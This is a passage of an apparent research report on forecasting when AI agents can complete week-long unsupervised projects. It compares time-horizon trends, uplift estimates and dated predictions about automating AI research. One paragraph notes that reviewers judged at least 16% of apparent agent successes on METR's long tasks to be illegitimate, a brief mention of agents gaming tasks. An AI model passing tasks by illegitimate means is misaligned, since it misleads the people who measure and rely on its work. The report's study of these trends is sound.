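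### Scoring the known projects

The table scores the three large software projects and Kirgis and colleagues' test on questions from unpublished papers.

| Rule | C compiler | Browser | Bun port | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from real demand | No, Carlini chose it | No, Lin chose it | No, but it met a real need | No, but the questions came from real research |
| Human time measured | No | No | No, Sumner estimated it | No, though the full papers took months |
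| Brief and scaffold frozen | No | Yes, during the run | No | Mostly |
| No interventions | No | Yes, during the run | No | A few |
| Blind client judgement | No | No | No, Sumner accepted it himself | Experts judged it, but not blind |
| Later inspection | None reported | Lin never meant it for real use | Yes, with 19 faults found | Experts had already rejected the papers |
| All attempts and costs published | Partly | No dollar figure | Partly, without Sumner's time | Largely, including the failures |
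| Authorised bounds | No breach reported | Unclear, since agents copied in outside code | Needed new rules during the run | No breach reported |

None of the four comes close to passing. A project as useful as the Bun port and as unsupervised as the browser would be much stronger evidence than either, even if a developer had chosen it.

The agents failed both research questions, which meet more of the rules than the software projects do. Two failures are too few to show that agents always fail at such work, because an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both questions a quarter of the time.

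The chat application that Rodriguez mentions would satisfy the rule on interventions, but the only evidence for this is Anthropic's own account. To find out whether the application counts as a week-long project, someone would have to time people building the same thing and ask a client to judge the result.

### Is the standard fair?

People rarely work for a week without help. They talk to colleagues, get comments on drafts and fix mistakes after delivery. They also fail. According to the blog emptysqua.re, some of the people METR timed gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours, even though METR paid extra for speed or success. It would be unfair to expect an agent to complete 80% of projects if professionals couldn't do so under the same rules.

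The professionals in the test provide a fairer standard. If clients accept only 70% of the professionals' work in the blind comparison, an agent that reaches 70% has matched them. Showing this takes more projects, because the professionals' success rate is also uncertain. The tester would need roughly 260 projects for each side to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good agent is no more than ten percentage points worse. Somewhat fewer would be enough if the agent and the professionals did the same projects and tended to succeed or fail on the same ones.

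The tester could also allow everyone one round of comments from the client. That would be a good test of whether agents can replace freelancers, but it wouldn't test unsupervised work. If professionals also did badly without comments, that would suggest such projects need supervision whoever does them.

Others may object that an agent can be very useful without working alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Each person was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is an early result from one task, and it compares two models rather than work with and without AI. But it shows how a better model can save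 people time while they remain involved throughout.

OpenAI surveyed its researchers on how much they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. In a separate question, the median was 40% of the team's headcount.

The objection is right about usefulness, and a company deciding whether to buy an agent should care more about results like these than about a test of unsupervised work. But autonomy affects how much work a company can do without hiring more people. Ten researchers working forty hours each have 400 hours a week. In that time they could complete 50 jobs like the one in METR's pilot if each job took eight hours of their time, or about 90 if each took 4.4. If an agent could do the job alone, and a researcher needed only half an hour to write the brief and judge the result, they could commission 800.

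## When do forecasters expect it to be crossed?

Nobody has run a test like this, so forecasters work from trends that already have data. The simplest method is to count how many times a time horizon has to double before it reaches forty hours. If the horizon is now h hours and doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂(40 / h)

Agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes, so their horizon has to grow 150-fold, or 7.2 doublings, to reach a work week. That would take about 26 months at the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, and 51 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months. The table repeats the calculation from other starting points.

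| Tasks and success level | Horizon now | Doublings needed | Forty hours if doubling takes 3.6 months | Forty hours if it takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's research tasks, 80% | 9 minutes, autumn 2026 | 8.1 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% | 16 minutes, October 2026 | 7.2 | December 2028 | January 2031 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% | 2.2 hours, October 2026 | 4.2 | January 2028 | March 2029 |
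| METR's tasks, 80%, Claude Mythos Preview | 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 3.7 | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| METR's new suite, 80%, inferred from the 50% horizon | Just under 8 hours, November 2026 | 2.4 | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The dates based on METR's tasks are relevant to the weaker readings of the limit. The OpenAI and Google dates are based on real work, but they may still be too early for the strong reading because OpenAI's successes can include human help.

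Errors in the starting point shift the forecast relatively little. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Removing that share would cut a 50% success rate to 42%, and on Mythos Preview's curve, it would reduce a 16-hour horizon to about 11 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents would make up the difference in two months.

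The doubling time matters much more, and OpenAI's data imply two very different ones. Between March and October, the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which would bring it to forty hours in July 2028. The implied 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. At that rate it would reach forty hours around 2040, though both figures are extrapolations and small errors in them could move the date by years.

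If Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes also exists in OpenAI's work, the first doubling from 16 minutes should be easy, which would save about three months. But a doubling time measured while models were crossing that stretch would be too short for predicting progress on longer tasks.

### If the doubling time changes

Suppose each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

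d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months, where d is the length of the first. Starting from 16 minutes with a first doubling of 3.6 months, the wait for forty hours is 19 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 36 months if each is 10% longer. Past data can hardly tell such small changes from noise.

Cotra describes one reason to expect shorter doubling times. A colleague at METR suggested that the difficulty of a long project depends on how long it would take a large team rather than one person. Long projects are easier to divide, so the team's time grows more slowly than the individual's. If agents' horizon measured in team time grows steadily, their horizon measured in one person's hours should grow faster and faster.

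METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much this assumption matters. In a 33-parameter forecasting model built by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, changing the parameter for whether doublings get harder could move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032.

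### Why not extend the freelance scores?

The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, which is 2.7 doublings in nine months. At that pace, it would reach 100% in April 2027, but a percentage can't keep doubling, and where it levels off depends on the projects that are left. Agents have presumably completed the easiest projects, and some of the others need abilities that current agents lack.

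An S-shaped curve through the same two scores reaches 50% around March 2027. But two points are too few to test the curve, and some of the rise between them came from a better set-up. Success on these projects didn't fall with length, so a higher success rate also wouldn't show that agents had become capable of longer projects.

### Dated forecasts and their definitions

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra recalls predicting on 14 January 2026 that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had at least some success on 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, including coming up with the ideas, by the end of 2026.

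The AI Futures Project forecasts broader milestones, including the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, the forecasters preferred to extrapolate uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, rather than METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles (an uplift of 1 means no speed-up) and extend that trend to the level they think full automation requires.

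Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then moved their dates much earlier because of METR's report on Anthropic. On 10 November, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

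A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to complete week-long open-ended projects unsupervised, but only in AI research. An AI that could automate all white-collar work would satisfy the strong reading. Agents could plausibly satisfy that reading before they can automate all white-collar work, so 35–65% is a minimum for these forecasters' probability that they do so before 2028. The forecasters' condition about a slowdown matters because, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

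Others who take these forecasts seriously are less confident. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target, which is not a probability estimate, is to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

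### Will faster research bring better judgement?

The case for an early date rests on recursive self-improvement. Based on METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. They consider this much more important than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on things like computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that conclusion, however, and changed its view of the possible obstacles several times.

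However, METR acknowledges that Anthropic's index covers work that is easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, based largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

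To turn faster progress into a date, the AI Futures Project has to make an assumption about research taste, the ability to choose which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Its simplest method extends recent progress in research taste in a straight line, which gives July or September 2027. A more detailed method keeps only the simulated futures from the project's older model that match METR's estimate of the speed-up. This gives a median of February 2027, partly because in the typical simulation AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Extending staff's own estimates of their uplift gives mid-2028.

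Direct tests of judgement, such as METR's evaluation-design task and the two rejected research papers, don't support that starting point. However, these tests used public models, while the speed-up at Anthropic came from unreleased models that may have better judgement. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

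Of the sceptics, Naam accepts that capabilities are growing but disputes how fast they grow on real work, while Witkin rejects METR's chart altogether as a basis for such forecasts. Neither gives a date for week-long projects. Cotra takes the possibility of a rapid takeoff much more seriously, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

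Naam's objection seems more convincing for the strong reading than for the weaker ones. Even if research at AI companies keeps getting faster, the horizon for work that people have to judge could grow slowly, and nobody has measured its doubling time.

### How did earlier forecasts do?

The outcomes below rely on the press figure of about forty hours for METR's latest 50% horizon.

| Forecast or expectation | When | What it implied | What happened by December 2026 |
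|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, extended | March 2025 | About 8 hours at 50% success by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025, and months of work by late 2026 | 27 minutes at the end of 2025, 3–4 hours by May 2026, and probably about 8 hours in November |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario | 2025 | 8 hours at 50% by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes, passing 8 hours in February 2026 |
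| Cotra's first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours at 50% by the end of 2026, with a range of 15–40 | About 40 hours |
| Cotra's revision | About a month later | Over 100 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours |

Extending the old trend gave horizons that were far too short, while several people who expected a sharp acceleration guessed too high. Cotra erred in both directions within about a month, as the outcome was at the top of her first range and less than half of her revised guess. Going from 40 to 100 hours would take almost five more months at the reported rate, so the horizon may still reach her revised guess, but later than she expected.

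Models fell behind the *AI 2027* curve, first by a few months and then by much more. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another user replied that the curve reached four hours by the end of that year and that no model seemed likely to get there in time. None did, and Mythos Preview came close to four hours about five months late. By late 2026, the curve had reached months of work. Even one month is about 170 hours, more than 20 times the 80% horizon implied by the November figure.

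Greenblatt had taken eight hours seriously as a possibility but had not firmly predicted it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but without the large jump he had thought possible. His forecast for the next year was too low. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's best estimate for Anthropic was about 2, and 1.3 was the bottom of METR's range.

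The AI Futures Project has also checked its own record. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But by November they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance.

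A 2025 forecast about messier work did badly. It circulated online, and Marcus dismissed it that year. The forecast was that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour. When the 12 months ended in spring 2026, METR's 50% horizon had passed 12 hours, but OpenAI's agents had recently succeeded on only 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.
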